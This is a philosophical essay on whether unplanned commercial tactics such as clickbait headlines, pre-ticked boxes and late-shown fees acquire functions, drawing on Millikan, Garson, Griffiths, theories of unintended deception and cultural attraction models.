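Cummins defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, regardless of the part's history. Clouds have the function of producing rain in the system that keeps soil moist, although they aren't there for that purpose. *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths, 1993) gives the example of a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe, which can work as a one-way valve. The dirt then has the function of controlling the flow, but this doesn't explain how it got there.

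A pre-ticked insurance box has a Cummins function from its first day online, however it got there, because it contributes to the company's capacity to earn money by selling insurance to people who overlook the box. But the investigator chooses which system to analyze. Someone who wants to explain why the support desk is so busy could equally say that the box has the function of generating refund requests.

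Cummins's account also requires that a part be able to perform its function. If customers learn to notice the box, it stops contributing to sales in this way and loses the function. On Millikan's account, it would have a function that it now fails to perform. Millikan thinks the two notions answer different questions. Cummins's explains how a page makes money, and hers explains why the page is there. We need hers to find out whether an unplanned tactic exists because of its effects.

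### The argument for tactics

With Millikan's rough definition, the argument that tactics acquire functions is short:

1. Later uses of a tactic are copies of earlier uses.
2. The earlier uses had effect F, partly because of the features that people copied.
3. The fact that they had effect F helps explain why people copied them.
4. Therefore, F is a direct proper function of the later uses.

To meet the full definition as well, the third premise has to include the claim that people copied these features rather than others because the others did worse. The argument doesn't settle which effect F stands for when a tactic has several. For now, F can stand for getting clicks.

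Some headlines state something surprising, leave out the reason, and end in "Here's why", as in "Your coffee is getting more expensive. Here's why". The words already have functions in English, but when a writer first tries the headline form, the form has no direct function yet because there are no earlier uses to copy. The headline has only the derived function it gets from the writer, who wants clicks.

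Suppose a site tests a headline against "Coffee prices rise after drought in Brazil". After 4,000 views each, the first headline has 60 clicks and the second has 40. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The site then shows the first headline to the next 100,000 visitors. These later displays are copies of a stored text that stayed in use because its earlier displays drew clicks, so the later displays plausibly have a direct function after a single test.

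However, that function belongs to the whole headline, because the test compared two complete sentences. The word "Your" may have brought in all the extra clicks. If the headline won by chance, even the whole headline doesn't meet Millikan's stricter definition, because its distinguishing features didn't cause the difference.

Next, a colleague who has seen the result writes "Your train is late again. Here's why". She has now copied the form, but the second premise may be false. If "Your" alone attracted the clicks, "Here's why" has no function of its own in getting them, and people copy it along with something that works. The expensive hotel rooms in which NCR's salesmen demonstrated cash registers may have been unnecessary in the same way.

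Suppose instead that the ending does raise clicks across many stories, and that writers keep using it for this reason and drop endings that do worse. Then all the premises are true, and "Here's why" has the direct function of getting clicks. It has this function even when a trainee uses it only because it sounds like a headline, because it sounds that way to her only after clicks made it common.

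The third premise is the hardest to establish outside the sites that ran tests. Nickl and colleagues found that more and more headlines contained words such as "why", but they had no data on which headlines succeeded. If writers copied this style only because they saw it everywhere, and clicks did not help make it common, then getting clicks is not a direct function of the style.

In one respect the argument is easier to make for tactics than for animals. In *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Matthen explains a distinction drawn by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose non-stripy tigers starved because their prey saw them coming. Their starvation would explain why most tigers are stripy, but arguably not why any particular tiger is, since that tiger inherited its stripes. Millikan disagrees because she thinks an ancestor's survival helps explain its descendants. But if the colleague copied "Here's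 why" because it had won, the earlier clicks are part of the reason her particular headline ends as it does.

### Copying a form without its words

Under Millikan's definition of reproduction, copying is always in some respect, so one headline can be a copy of another even if they share only the words "Here's why". If the coffee headline had ended in "The reason may surprise you", the colleague's headline about trains probably would have too. Her headline therefore reproduces the earlier one in its ending, and only the ending can get a function from this history.

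A more serious problem is that similar things don't always come from copying. Origgi and Sperber (2000), in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, point out that "reproduction" can mean either copying or repeatedly producing the same kind of thing, for example from a mold. They argue that children learn a language by working out a grammar rather than by copying sentences, and that children with different evidence reach similar grammars because their minds are built to do so.

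Anyone who speaks English can come up with "Here's why". If many writers did so independently, the first premise is false for their headlines, however many clicks they got. A few shared words are therefore weak evidence of copying. An odd detail that serves no purpose, such as the same spelling mistake in two companies' sales scripts, would be much better evidence.

### When the writer wants something else

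People can use a copied thing for a purpose of their own. In Origgi and Sperber's example, a hammer that somebody uses as a paperweight still has the direct function of driving nails, since that is why people keep making hammers. In *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, Millikan likewise distinguishes the purposes of memes, which include proverbs and techniques, from the purposes of the people who copy them.

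Direct and derived functions can conflict. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, reports an example that Millikan discussed in 2005. The phrase "pass the salt" has the direct function of getting the hearer to pass the salt. Somebody who says it sarcastically may want the opposite, and that use then has a contrary derived function.

A health reporter might end a headline with "Here's why" because she wants patients to understand a change in their medicine. Her headline has the derived function of showing them that an explanation follows. If the form is common because it gets clicks, the headline also has the direct function of getting clicks. The two functions are usually compatible, since patients have to click to read the explanation. They conflict if she puts the full explanation in the headline's second half, hoping that busy patients won't need to click.

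Some critics think a theory of functions shouldn't allow such conflicts. Garson compares this to objecting to a theory of belief because it lets people hold contradictory beliefs. He adds that conflicts also arise in biology, where selection can favor aggression in individual water striders while working against it at the level of groups. Allowing conflicts seems useful for tactics because it lets us describe an honest writer who uses a form that spread because it exploits readers, without implying that she wants to exploit them or that the form's history doesn't matter.

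Pages that nobody composed can also have derived functions. A program that assembles page variants and installs the most profitable one resembles the chameleon's skin. Its makers built it to find whatever page its particular visitors will buy from. The page it installs has the derived function of selling to those visitors, even if the page is entirely new and nobody ever copies it.

### Selection and fitness outside biology

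The philosopher Beth Preston doubts that biological concepts can identify the functions of human products. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, she argues that selection doesn't pick out functions correctly in either biology or culture, and that fitness has no cultural counterpart. She recommends studying how people reproduce and use things.

Her doubt about selection is reasonable for many everyday objects. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga similarly says that his umbrella would have the same function if it were the only model on the market and no other type had ever existed. People copy umbrellas because umbrellas keep them dry, whether or not the design beat a rival. But A/B tests always compare actual rivals, and the editor usually keeps the one that did best.

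Fitness is a harder problem. An animal's fitness depends roughly on how many offspring it can expect to have, but artifacts such as headlines and hammers don't have offspring. Griffiths proposes that an artifact's fitness is its propensity to be reproduced, compared with the alternatives. He admits that this is vague when the alternatives exist only in a designer's mind, but says it can be more precise when people try out real ones.

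Within a test, a headline's fitness can be very precise. A headline with the advantage that Robertson and colleagues found for one negative word would beat an otherwise equal rival about 55% of the time. If the editor always keeps the winner, the headlines' chances of staying in use are 0.55 and 0.45. Biologists often set the fitness of the fittest variant at 1, which gives the rival a fitness of about 0.82. But these numbers cover only one contest on one site. They don't measure how many writers elsewhere will imitate the winner, and there is no obvious way to calculate that.

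Preston's objection is therefore stronger against claims about sales scripts or the news industry than against claims about a single test. Considering only reproduction and use, as she suggests, rather than selection and fitness would probably lead to a similar conclusion about "Here's why", because publishers reproduce the form and use it to get clicks.

### Elster's feedback loop

In the early 1980s, the social theorist Jon Elster complained that social scientists often explain a practice by pointing out whom it benefits, without showing how the benefit keeps the practice going. He accepted a functional explanation only if the practice had an effect that benefited some group, the people involved neither intended nor recognized this effect, and the effect maintained the practice through a causal loop that ran through the group.

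Most functional explanations in the social sciences fail because nobody can show the feedback loop through which a practice's effects keep it in place. A/B tests are unusually good at providing that loop. StubHub, for instance, adopted the practice of revealing fees late in the purchase right after its experiment, so we don't have to speculate about how the extra revenue could have kept the practice in place.

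However, StubHub's case doesn't meet Elster's other conditions, because its managers knew that showing fees late raised revenue. He would call this an ordinary explanation in terms of what people decided and why. Sad words in Upworthy's headlines fit his conditions better. They benefited the company by increasing clicks, and probably nobody there knew they had this effect. Editors provided the feedback by keeping the winning headlines. To complete the explanation, one would only have to show that headlines with sad words were more likely to stay in use.

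Under Millikan's theory, a tactic can have selling as its direct function whether people keep it because they know it sells or don't understand why it succeeds. Elster's conditions still help identify the unplanned cases, which no one's intentions fully explain.

### Persistence without copying

A company might test a pre-ticked box once and leave it on the payment page for ten years, without any other company copying it. It seems more natural to say that the box lasted while the alternatives disappeared, though one can also say that every display of the page is a copy of the stored version.

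Garson's generalized selected effects theory covers copied and tested tactics directly. Under this theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that led it to reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals in the same population. Garson developed the theory partly with neurons in mind. Neurons don't have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and he thinks this is enough to give them new functions.

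Another philosopher, Brandon Conley, replies that Millikan's derived functions already cover such cases, since the brain mechanism that removes some connections and keeps others has its own function. Garson concedes that this would work but finds it cumbersome. Roloff defends derived functions as a natural part of Millikan's theory. Both approaches imply that the pre-ticked box has a function, which Garson derives from the box's success against its rivals and Conley's approach derives from the purpose of the testing process.

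Garson's theory has to avoid giving functions to too many things. On a beach, soft rocks erode first and hard ones persist because of their hardness, but resisting erosion isn't the function of hardness, and a rock that wears away hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others. Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, then suggested a pile of rocks in the surf, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbors. Critics proposed other examples, in which rocks smash into each other as they roll down a mountain or are left in a rock tumbler.

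Peter Schulte proposed that the members of a population must compete, meaning that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one isn't competing in this sense, because it gains nothing by doing so. Garson thought this proposal was nearly right but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others by doing something that helps it survive, but it isn't competing with them by fouling the water. He also saw no reason to exclude cooperation.

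In the 2024 revision, the members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing. They must do so by using a common resource in a way that helps or hinders the others in using it. Animals that drink from the same pool qualify, but rocks don't, because they aren't using anything.

### Whether rival headlines form a population

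Four headlines for one story are clearly of the same type, and their common resource would be readers. If the four share 15,200 views, each gets about 3,800, and adding a fifth would reduce that to about 3,040.

But during an ordinary A/B test, a good headline doesn't take readers away from a bad one. The site assigns headlines at random, regardless of clicks, so it shows a popular headline no more often than an unpopular one. Garson discusses a similar case devised by Lewontin, in which two strains of bacteria grow at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Lewontin thought this was natural selection, but the strains aren't a population in Garson's sense.

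The headlines do affect each other when the test ends, because the site has room for only one headline on that story and the winner gets all the future readers. If the second-best headline had been slightly better, it would have taken those readers from the winner. The headlines therefore meet Garson's requirement, but only because the editor keeps a single version. Some testing programs send more visitors to the leading version while the test is still running, so in those tests the headlines start competing earlier.

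Sales lines can be harder to classify. If salesmen in a hundred separate towns each have one opening line, and each drops it if it sells to fewer than one customer in ten, the weak lines disappear and the strong ones remain. No salesman's line affects another's chances, so the lines aren't a population in Garson's sense and the survivors get no functions from having lasted. This is odd, because they lasted for the same reason as the winner of a test. Garson could reply that each salesman would have tried other lines, which compete for the time he spends with customers. That reply works for a salesman who alternates between several lines, but less well for one who has only ever used one.

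A whole industry is somewhere in between. Headline forms compete for space on the same site and for readers on the same Facebook feed, but a headline in Sydney has little effect on one in Delhi. John Matthewson, whose work Garson discusses, argues that being a population comes in degrees, and that having a function therefore does too. On that view, the phrase "Here's why" could have a function to a greater degree within one heavily tested site than across the world's news.

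Requiring copying doesn't solve the problem of excess functions either. Garson describes a machine, invented by Kenneth Schaffner, that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often and become more common, but Schaffner didn't think their smoothness had a function. Garson hoped his population requirement would also exclude such cases. It isn't clear that it does, because if each gap has room for only one bearing, the bearings share a resource. Automated page testing looks similar, except that people build testing programs to favor pages that sell, while Schaffner's machine favors smooth bearings by accident.

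### Artifacts and their makers

Headlines and checkout pages are artifacts, and Griffiths argues that a maker's intentions can't fully explain what an artifact is for. In societies with simple technology, people may try out various shapes for a tool over many generations. They copy the best-balanced shape more often until it becomes standard, perhaps without anyone ever realizing that balance was the reason. He thinks the shape still has the function of balancing the tool. An unplanned tactic that wins tests for reasons nobody understands would have a function in the same way.

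Griffiths also allows for selection that happens in a designer's head. Some old racing cars had tapered tails that were supposed to reduce drag but didn't, because the designers had a false theory. He says the tail still has the function of reducing drag, because the designers chose it over alternatives they imagined would do worse. An Upworthy writer who rejected 24 headlines at her desk made the same kind of choice, judging them by imagined readers where a test would use real ones. On Griffiths's account, if she kept a frightening word to attract readers, the word had that function, even though frightening words reduced clicks.

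The two kinds of selection can give the same thing different functions. If pigeon breeders favor long tails because they wrongly believe that long tails make pigeons faster, the tail's function as a human product is speed. Its biological function, Griffiths says, is to fool people into thinking it is useful. Similarly, online shop owners might keep buying a countdown timer add-on because they wrongly believe that it increases sales. The owners would intend the timer to hurry customers, but it would spread because it convinces owners that it works.

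A tactic can also lose its function. For Griffiths, a trait becomes a vestige when it has stopped contributing to survival and reproduction through its old effect for so long that variation and selection would normally have reduced it. On a site that tests headlines every day, a type of headline could become a vestige within months of readers losing interest in it. It might stay in use for another reason, such as house style, but it would no longer have the function of getting clicks. A printed sales script that nobody compares with alternatives could take decades to become a vestige.

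Artiga combines intention and reproduction in a single theory. An artifact most clearly has the function F when people have reproduced things of its type partly because they had effect F, and someone who controls the artifact designs, makes or uses it for F. Hammers meet both conditions. Either condition is enough for a function, but a thing that meets only one is a marginal case. An amulet against the evil eye meets only the intention condition. A totem pole may last because it strengthens a tribe's identity, even though nobody intends that effect, so this function depends on reproduction alone.

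By this standard, getting clicks is a clear function of "Here's why" if writers want clicks and copy the form because it gets them. The first such headline was a marginal case because its writer wanted clicks but had no earlier headline to copy. The sad words at Upworthy, if they spread through winning tests without anyone noticing, are marginal in the same way as the totem pole. A marginal case fits the concept of a function less well, but its effect on readers may still be large.

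Artiga's theory also implies that an unplanned effect is not a function when it first appears. When the saleswoman in Arizona doubled the turquoise prices by mistake, nobody intended the higher prices to make the jewelry look better, and nobody had copied them from earlier prices that worked, so making the jewelry look better was not their function. If the owner had kept the high prices because they sold the jewelry, and other stores had copied them for the same reason, selling jewelry would clearly have become their function. If none of these owners had realized that tourists were judging quality by price, they would still have intended only the sales.

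## Whether a tactic is selected for clicks or for manipulating

Suppose a news site runs the headline "Doctors want people to stop eating this fruit". The article is about grapefruit, which interferes with some common medicines, and the doctors mean patients who take them. Most readers take none of these medicines, but many think the warning applies to everyone. They get worried, click to find out which fruit, and see some advertisements. The headline wins its A/B test, and the site starts using the same form for other stories.

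The headline's form now plausibly has a function, but it had several effects in sequence. It gave readers a false idea of the danger, made them curious, got them to click and earned the site money. An editor might say its function is to get clicks, since the test counted nothing else, while a critic might say it is to mislead people.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection for a trait and selection of a trait helps with part of this disagreement. Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms with it do better on average, whatever the cause.

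Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes that get smaller at each level. All the small balls happen to be red, so only red balls reach the bottom. There is selection of red balls, but only selection for being small, because a large red ball would get stuck. Similarly, headlines without commas might win more often on a site just because its best writer dislikes commas. Deleting the commas from another writer's headlines would then not help them win.

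The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that when two traits always occur together, nothing in nature settles which one is selected for. Nature has no mind that could prefer one, and he thought there were no laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replies that the question is about causes, which biologists can investigate by experiment. Headlines are easier to investigate than animals because an editor can change one feature and leave the rest alone.

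The same reasoning applies to a headline's effects. If the readers who misunderstood the grapefruit headline were no more likely to click than the others, misleading them was a side effect, like the color of the balls. If they clicked because they misunderstood it, their misunderstanding helped the headline win.

### Choosing a link in the chain

Even if the error did help, Sober's distinction doesn't tell us whether the tactic's function is to mislead people or to get clicks, because misleading people causes the clicks. Philosophers have had the same problem with leopard frogs, which snap at small dark moving things that, in their habitat, were usually flies (Artiga, 2011, *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*). Natural selection could have favored this mechanism for detecting dark moving things, flies or food.

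Many philosophers tried to decide what the frog's mechanism is for by asking whether it would have evolved under different conditions. It would not have evolved if the dark things had been pellets, so it seems to be for detecting flies. But it would not have evolved if flies had not been nutritious either, so perhaps it is for detecting food. In *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, Goode and Griffiths (1995) object to using the distinction in this way. As Artiga recounts their argument, the same reasoning implies that frogs and all other animals detect "fitness-enhancing things".

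The editor's answer, that the headline is for getting clicks, has a similar weakness. The argument for it is that the site would have dropped the headline if misleading readers had not brought clicks. But the site would also have stopped pursuing clicks if they had earned it nothing. By this reasoning, every tactic on every commercial site is for making money, which doesn't help distinguish a trick from a good headline.

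One solution is to count every link in the causal chain as a function. A lockpick opens doors by moving pins, and it would be odd to say that it isn't for moving pins because it is for opening doors. Another solution, which the philosopher Vladimir Krstić takes from Garson's theory of functions, is to count only the most immediate effect. The heart's function would then be to beat, and the circulation of blood would be a beneficial result. Similarly, the grapefruit headline's function would be to mislead, and the clicks would be a result.

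The rule works less well for "You won't believe what happened next". Readers may become curious before they form a false expectation, in which case the function would be to arouse curiosity. It seems wrong for the verdict to depend on the order of two thoughts that take less than a second. Counting every link avoids this problem and allows both the editor and the critic to be right.

### Deceiving people without knowing it

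Most philosophers hold that deceivers must intend to mislead, which separates deception from honest mistakes but excludes deception by insects. Biologists usually require instead that the deceiver gains and the victim loses, which excludes white lies. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, propose a definition that handles all three cases: something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone and does so. The function can come from a person's intention or from natural selection.

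Their definition also distinguishes mistakes from deception. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms the others without deceiving them. Monkeys have alarm calls because the calls were accurate often enough, so misinforming is not their function.

In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), Krstić extends this approach to people who don't realize that they are misleading anyone. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gives four conditions for a behavior M with a result F in a context C:

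1. F is the result of M in C.
2. M produces F by misleading.
3. The function of M in C is to mislead.
4. Partly because it has this function, M contributes to misleading someone.

Only conditions 3 and 4 are necessary for deception, and together they are sufficient. Conditions 1 and 2 describe the benefit that normally explains why the behavior exists. For example, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. The female gets food by misleading the males, but presumably she doesn't know she is misleading them.

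Krstić calls people deceptive if the function of their behavior is to mislead, and deceitful if they intend to mislead. Someone who has only the result in mind can be deceptive without being deceitful. His best example is the women of Renaissance Venice who used belladonna extract to widen their pupils because people considered wide pupils beautiful. According to modern studies, pupils widen most when people look at someone they find sexually stimulating, and men are most attracted to large pupils in women. Krstić concludes that belladonna made women attractive by giving a false impression of arousal. The women couldn't have known this, so they intended only to look beautiful.

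The example depends on belladonna having attracted men by giving them a false impression, which is plausible but uncertain. If men simply like large pupils, as they might like blue eyes, belladonna didn't work by misleading them. Even if it did mislead them, that was its function only if the false impression helped keep belladonna in use.

A seller can be in the same position. Suppose a butcher tells customers that his chickens contain no added hormones, and notices that they buy more when he does. The claim is true, but American law bans giving hormones to any chicken, and he doesn't know this. Customers conclude that his competitors' chickens contain added hormones. If that false conclusion is why they buy more, the claim works by misleading them. Once he keeps making it because it sells, misleading plausibly becomes its function. He is then deceptive but not deceitful. If he learns about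 the law and carries on because he knows what customers will think, he becomes deceitful too.

The first time he said it, he may only have been answering a question, and misleading was not yet the line's function.

### Is the argument circular?

Krstić uses cases like belladonna to support his theory, and uses the theory to show that they are deception. To answer the charge of circularity, he argues that the cases also qualify under rival theories of animal deception. The most common one requires a false signal that systematically benefits the sender and misleads or harms the receiver. Another, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, requires a strategy that exploits a response which would benefit the receiver in a different situation. Krstić thinks belladonna meets both definitions. He also compares it to coloring that makes an animal's horns look bigger.

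This makes the argument less circular, but it probably won't convince anyone who thinks human deception requires an intention. The rival theories were built to cover animals that have no intentions, so naturally they also cover people who don't intend to deceive. Krstić adds that people often feel tricked when they discover someone was wearing a lot of makeup, even if that person didn't mean to mislead them. But they may feel tricked because they suspect the person did mean to.

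Whether the butcher deceived his customers makes little difference to them. They bought chicken because of a false belief, and he kept the line because it led them to buy.

### From misleading to manipulating

Krstić originally wanted to explain deception as a kind of manipulation but gave up the idea, so his theory doesn't cover what else manipulation involves. Misleading someone is not enough to count as manipulation, because a person who praises a friend's terrible haircut may only want to make the friend feel better, without getting him to do anything.

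A tactic can also be manipulative without misleading anyone. A shop can hurry customers with a countdown to a real deadline, and a company can wear people down with a cancellation process they fully understand. A tactic plausibly has a manipulative function if it has worked by tricking or pressuring people instead of giving them reasons, and if this helps explain why it was kept or copied.

Unlike Klenk's definition, this condition excludes the honest headline about bus fares, which gets its clicks by telling passengers something they need to know.

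True statements can be part of trickery as well as pressure. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) gives the example of a double bluff, in which someone who knows that you distrust him truthfully tells you that a road is dangerous so that you will think it is safe. The paper also argues that hiding the truth is deception only if it causes or maintains a false belief or some simpler false representation. A headline that merely withholds the name of a fruit therefore doesn't deceive anyone. Showing fees late on StubHub did deceive visitors who took the first price they saw for the full price, even though they saw the correct total before paying.

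Often a headline tricks only some of the people who click. Suppose the grapefruit headline gets 20 more clicks than its rival, 4 from patients who need the warning and 16 from people who misunderstood the headline. Without the misunderstanding, its lead would shrink to 4 clicks, which could easily be luck. Misleading people would then explain most but not all of the lead.

### Whether a trick can last without honest uses

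Millikan argues that forms of language persist because speakers and hearers both gain from them often enough. If people who heard "the bridge is closed" usually found it open, they would stop taking detours, and speakers would have less reason to say it. Similarly, the ending "Here's why" presumably lasts because writers get clicks and readers usually get an explanation.

A site could also put "Here's why" above an article that explains nothing. Readers would click because they had learned from other articles to expect an explanation. The phrase in general would not have the function of misleading readers, just as alarm calls in general don't have the function of misleading those who hear them. But if the site kept doing this because it brought clicks, that habit could have the function of misleading readers.

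Artiga and Paternotte's account of mimicry helps explain how a trick can depend on honest uses and still have its own function. In their definition, a deception is a partial copy of a model, and its function is to cause the same representation the model would cause, except that the representation is false. For example, a stick insect copies a twig, and a liar copies an honest speaker.

Artiga and Paternotte argue that a deceptive trait can acquire a function from a recent history of selection, even if its victims keep getting better at detecting it. They add that a trait can be an adaptation even if it succeeds only while it is rare. Many mimics do worse as they become more common. Some male scorpion flies, for instance, imitate females to get food from other males, which could hardly work if every male did it. The decline in Upworthy's click rate is consistent with a trick becoming too common,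 but it may have had other causes.

A false countdown can work for a new online shop that has never set a real deadline, because its customers have met real deadlines elsewhere. The resulting loss of trust mostly hurts other shops, so the new shop has little reason to stop.

How much readers benefit also has less influence on headlines than on ordinary speech. Publishers decide which headlines to copy, and readers affect that decision mainly by clicking, which they do before they know whether the article is any good. A site with a steady supply of new visitors could keep using a trick that disappoints nearly every visitor once. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* raise the more general problem of how to distinguish ideas and habits that people copy because they are useful from those that "exploit or trick us". For headlines, one way to do this is to find out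 whether people would still click if they knew what they were getting.

Tactics that use pressure can work regardless of what customers believe. For example, an exhausting cancellation process can stop customers from cancelling even if they don't believe any of the claims it presents.

### An experiment

A site could test whether clicks on a headline depend on readers' mistaken expectations about the article. The headline would be "Your coffee is getting more expensive", with or without "Here's why". The article would either explain the price rise or only report it. Half of the readers would also see an accurate note under the headline, either "Explains the causes" or "Does not explain the causes". The site would randomly assign readers to the eight resulting combinations.

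Readers click before they see the article, so without notes each headline should do equally well with both articles. Suppose the click-through rate is then 1.0% for the plain headline and 1.5% for the one with "Here's why". The table shows four possible results for "Here's why" when readers see the notes.

| CTR with "Explains the causes" | CTR with "Does not explain the causes" | What this would suggest |
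|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.0% | The extra clicks on the empty article depend on a false expectation |
| 1.5% | 1.25% | About half of those extra clicks depend on it |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | Misleading readers is a side effect, and something else brings in the clicks |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | Any note removes the advantage, perhaps because it makes people pause |

The first result would show that the phrase gets clicks by misleading readers when the article is empty. It would also show that the phrase works honestly above the other article, because what it leads readers to expect there is true. The third result would show that the phrase doesn't work by tricking readers, but it wouldn't rule out pressure, since a headline can frighten people who know exactly what the article contains.

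As a check, the site can test whether the warning also lowers the plain headline's click rate. If it does, some readers don't want an article without an explanation, and the site should compare the two headlines under the same warning. Readers may also distrust a page if its headline offers a reason and the warning contradicts it. The site could reduce this problem by giving the warning on an earlier page.

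To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 1.5% from 1.0%, the site would need about 7,700 readers per group. Distinguishing 1.5% from 1.25% would take about 34,000 per group. The site would also have to repeat the experiment with other stories. Because a tactic's function depends on why people kept it in the past, the results would be most informative if the site had adopted the phrase recently, when its readers were similar to those in the experiment.

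To find out whether the trick depends on honest uses of the phrase, the site could drop the notes and follow individual readers for several months. One group would always get an explanation after clicking on "Here's why", and a second group never would. If the phrase lost its advantage only in the second group, the trick would depend on trust that honest articles had built up. If it lost its advantage in both groups, boredom would better explain the loss. If it kept its advantage in both, the second group either hadn't learned to expect an empty article or didn't mind getting one.

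## Cultural attraction as an explanation without selection

Writers may have spread a phrase like "Here's why" without paying attention to clicks. Writers usually change the headlines they copy, and if most of them make changes in the same direction, they will all end up with the same style, even if it never won a test.

This is the central idea of cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber first outlined in 1996. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a folktale that changes with each telling but stays much the same over the years, because the tellers' changes tend to lead back to a standard version. Theorists call such a point of convergence an attractor.

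### Rebuilding ideas

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that people often rebuild what they learn instead of copying it. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to work out its meaning from remarks about a particular terrier, and that meaning must include all dogs and exclude cats. Similarly, a student who sees a lecturer misspell a word will probably write it correctly in her notes. If she only copied, she would pass the mistake on to anyone who copied from her.

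When people rebuild a form, it stays stable only if their changes converge. For example, people have similar color vision, so they settle on much the same typical red whichever samples they learned from. Their ideas of crimson differ more, because nothing in their vision draws them to one shade.

Claidière and colleagues point out that calling something an attractor describes a pattern without explaining it. Explaining it requires finding what pushes people's changes in that direction, which could be their psychology or something in their surroundings. For example, writers might leave the answer out of a headline because they think an open question sounds livelier, or because the answer doesn't fit on the page.

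Writers might also leave out the answer to get clicks. Claidière and colleagues count guided variation as one cause of attraction, and give the example of fishermen who imagine how a hook will work before they make it. So a tactic that spread by attraction may still be planned. If writers leave out the answer because they know curious readers will click, the tactic has many designers, even if nobody tests it. It is unplanned only if the writers have some other reason, such as their own taste.

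In the theory's broad sense, attraction covers every process that makes a form more common, including selection. Attraction and selection are easier to compare if "attraction" refers only to the changes people make when they pass something on.

### How a form can reach 75% without success

Suppose news sites keep adapting each other's headlines without regard to clicks, and each headline leads to exactly one new headline per round. In each round, writers add a curiosity gap to 30% of the plain headlines and remove it from 10% of the headlines that have one.

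If 10% of headlines have a gap at first, 36% have one after the first round (90% of the original 10%, plus 30% of the other 90%). The share rises to about 52%, 61% and 67% over the next three rounds. It stops rising when writers add as many gaps as they remove. If q is the share with a gap, this happens when 0.30 × (1 − q) = 0.10 × q, so q = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75%.

The share of headlines with a gap eventually settles at 75%, wherever it starts. If it started at 95%, for example, it would fall to 87% after one round.

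Attraction doesn't need one form to be kept more often than another. The headline example has such a difference, since 90% of gap headlines keep their form and only 70% of plain ones do, so one could call it selection. Claidière and colleagues model a case without this difference, using two pronunciations of "data", the Latin-sounding "dar-ta" and the more English-sounding "day-ta". In their model, each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if "day-ta" begins as one use in a thousand, it makes up 86% of uses after 40 rounds. It takes over despite having less influence, since each "day-ta" leads to only 5.1 new uses in total and each "dar-ta" leads to nine.

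### Adding a difference in success

Now suppose that sites reuse gap headlines w times as often as plain ones because gap headlines get more clicks. The share with a gap after reuse is then r = wq/(wq + 1 − q). Writers rewrite some of the headlines as before, which changes the share to 0.9r + 0.3(1 − r). The table shows where the share settles for different values of w. The last column assumes that writers copy more faithfully and rewrite only a tenth as many headlines.

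| Reuse of gap headlines compared with plain ones (w) | Final share if writers rewrite 30% of plain and 10% of gap headlines | Final share if they rewrite 3% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 50% | 6% |
| Equally often | 75% | 75% |
| 1.2 times as often | 79% | 95% |
| Twice as often | 85% | 98% |

When writers often rewrite headlines, the success of a type of headline has little effect on how common it becomes. Gap headlines can make up half of all headlines even if sites reuse them only half as often as plain ones. They can never exceed 90%, however many clicks they get, because writers turn a tenth of them into plain ones. When writers rarely rewrite headlines, the same 20% advantage makes nearly all headlines gap headlines.

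Attraction can also be much faster than selection. Without rewriting, a form that sites reuse 1.2 times as often as its rival needs about 24 rounds to grow from 10% to 90%. Rewriting at the higher rates takes it from 10% to 61% in three rounds, so a style can spread very quickly without being very successful.

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, separate the two causes with an equation by George Price:

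w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx)

Let x be 1 if a headline has a gap and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be how often sites reuse it. The left side is the average reuse rate times the change in the share of headlines with a gap. The first term on the right measures how much more often sites reuse headlines with a gap than those without, which is selection. The second measures how writers change the headlines they reuse, which is attraction.

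For instance, if 60% of headlines have a gap and sites reuse them 1.2 times as often as other headlines, the share rises to 68.6% in the next round at the higher rewriting rates. Each term is 0.048 and the average reuse rate is 1.12, so selection and attraction each contribute about 4.3 percentage points. At 79%, selection still adds about 2.8 points per round, but rewriting removes the same amount, so the share stays constant.

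### Henrich and Boyd's reply

Henrich and Boyd showed that strong attractors can make selection matter more. Some defenders of attraction had argued that attraction is so strong that selection hardly matters.

In Illinois, farmers often pay for rented land with part of the harvest. Almost all contracts either split the crop equally or give the landowner twice the farmer's share, although the quality of the land varies a great deal. Simple ratios are probably easier to think about and remember, so someone who hears of an odd ratio between these two may mistake it for one of them.

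In their model, every idea is a number between 0 and 1, with an attractor at each end. A learner picks a person to learn from and forms an idea that is closer to the nearer attractor than that person's. In one simulation of 200 people, learners moved half of the remaining distance to the attractor each time, and those with ideas near 1 were about 5% more likely to be imitated than those near 0. Five such steps remove 97% of the distance, so the intermediate ideas soon disappeared. Attraction then had no further effect, and the small advantage in imitation slowly moved the population towards 1.

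The same could happen to headlines. If writers turn every half-teasing headline into either a full summary or a complete tease, only those two forms remain, and which one becomes more common can depend on clicks.

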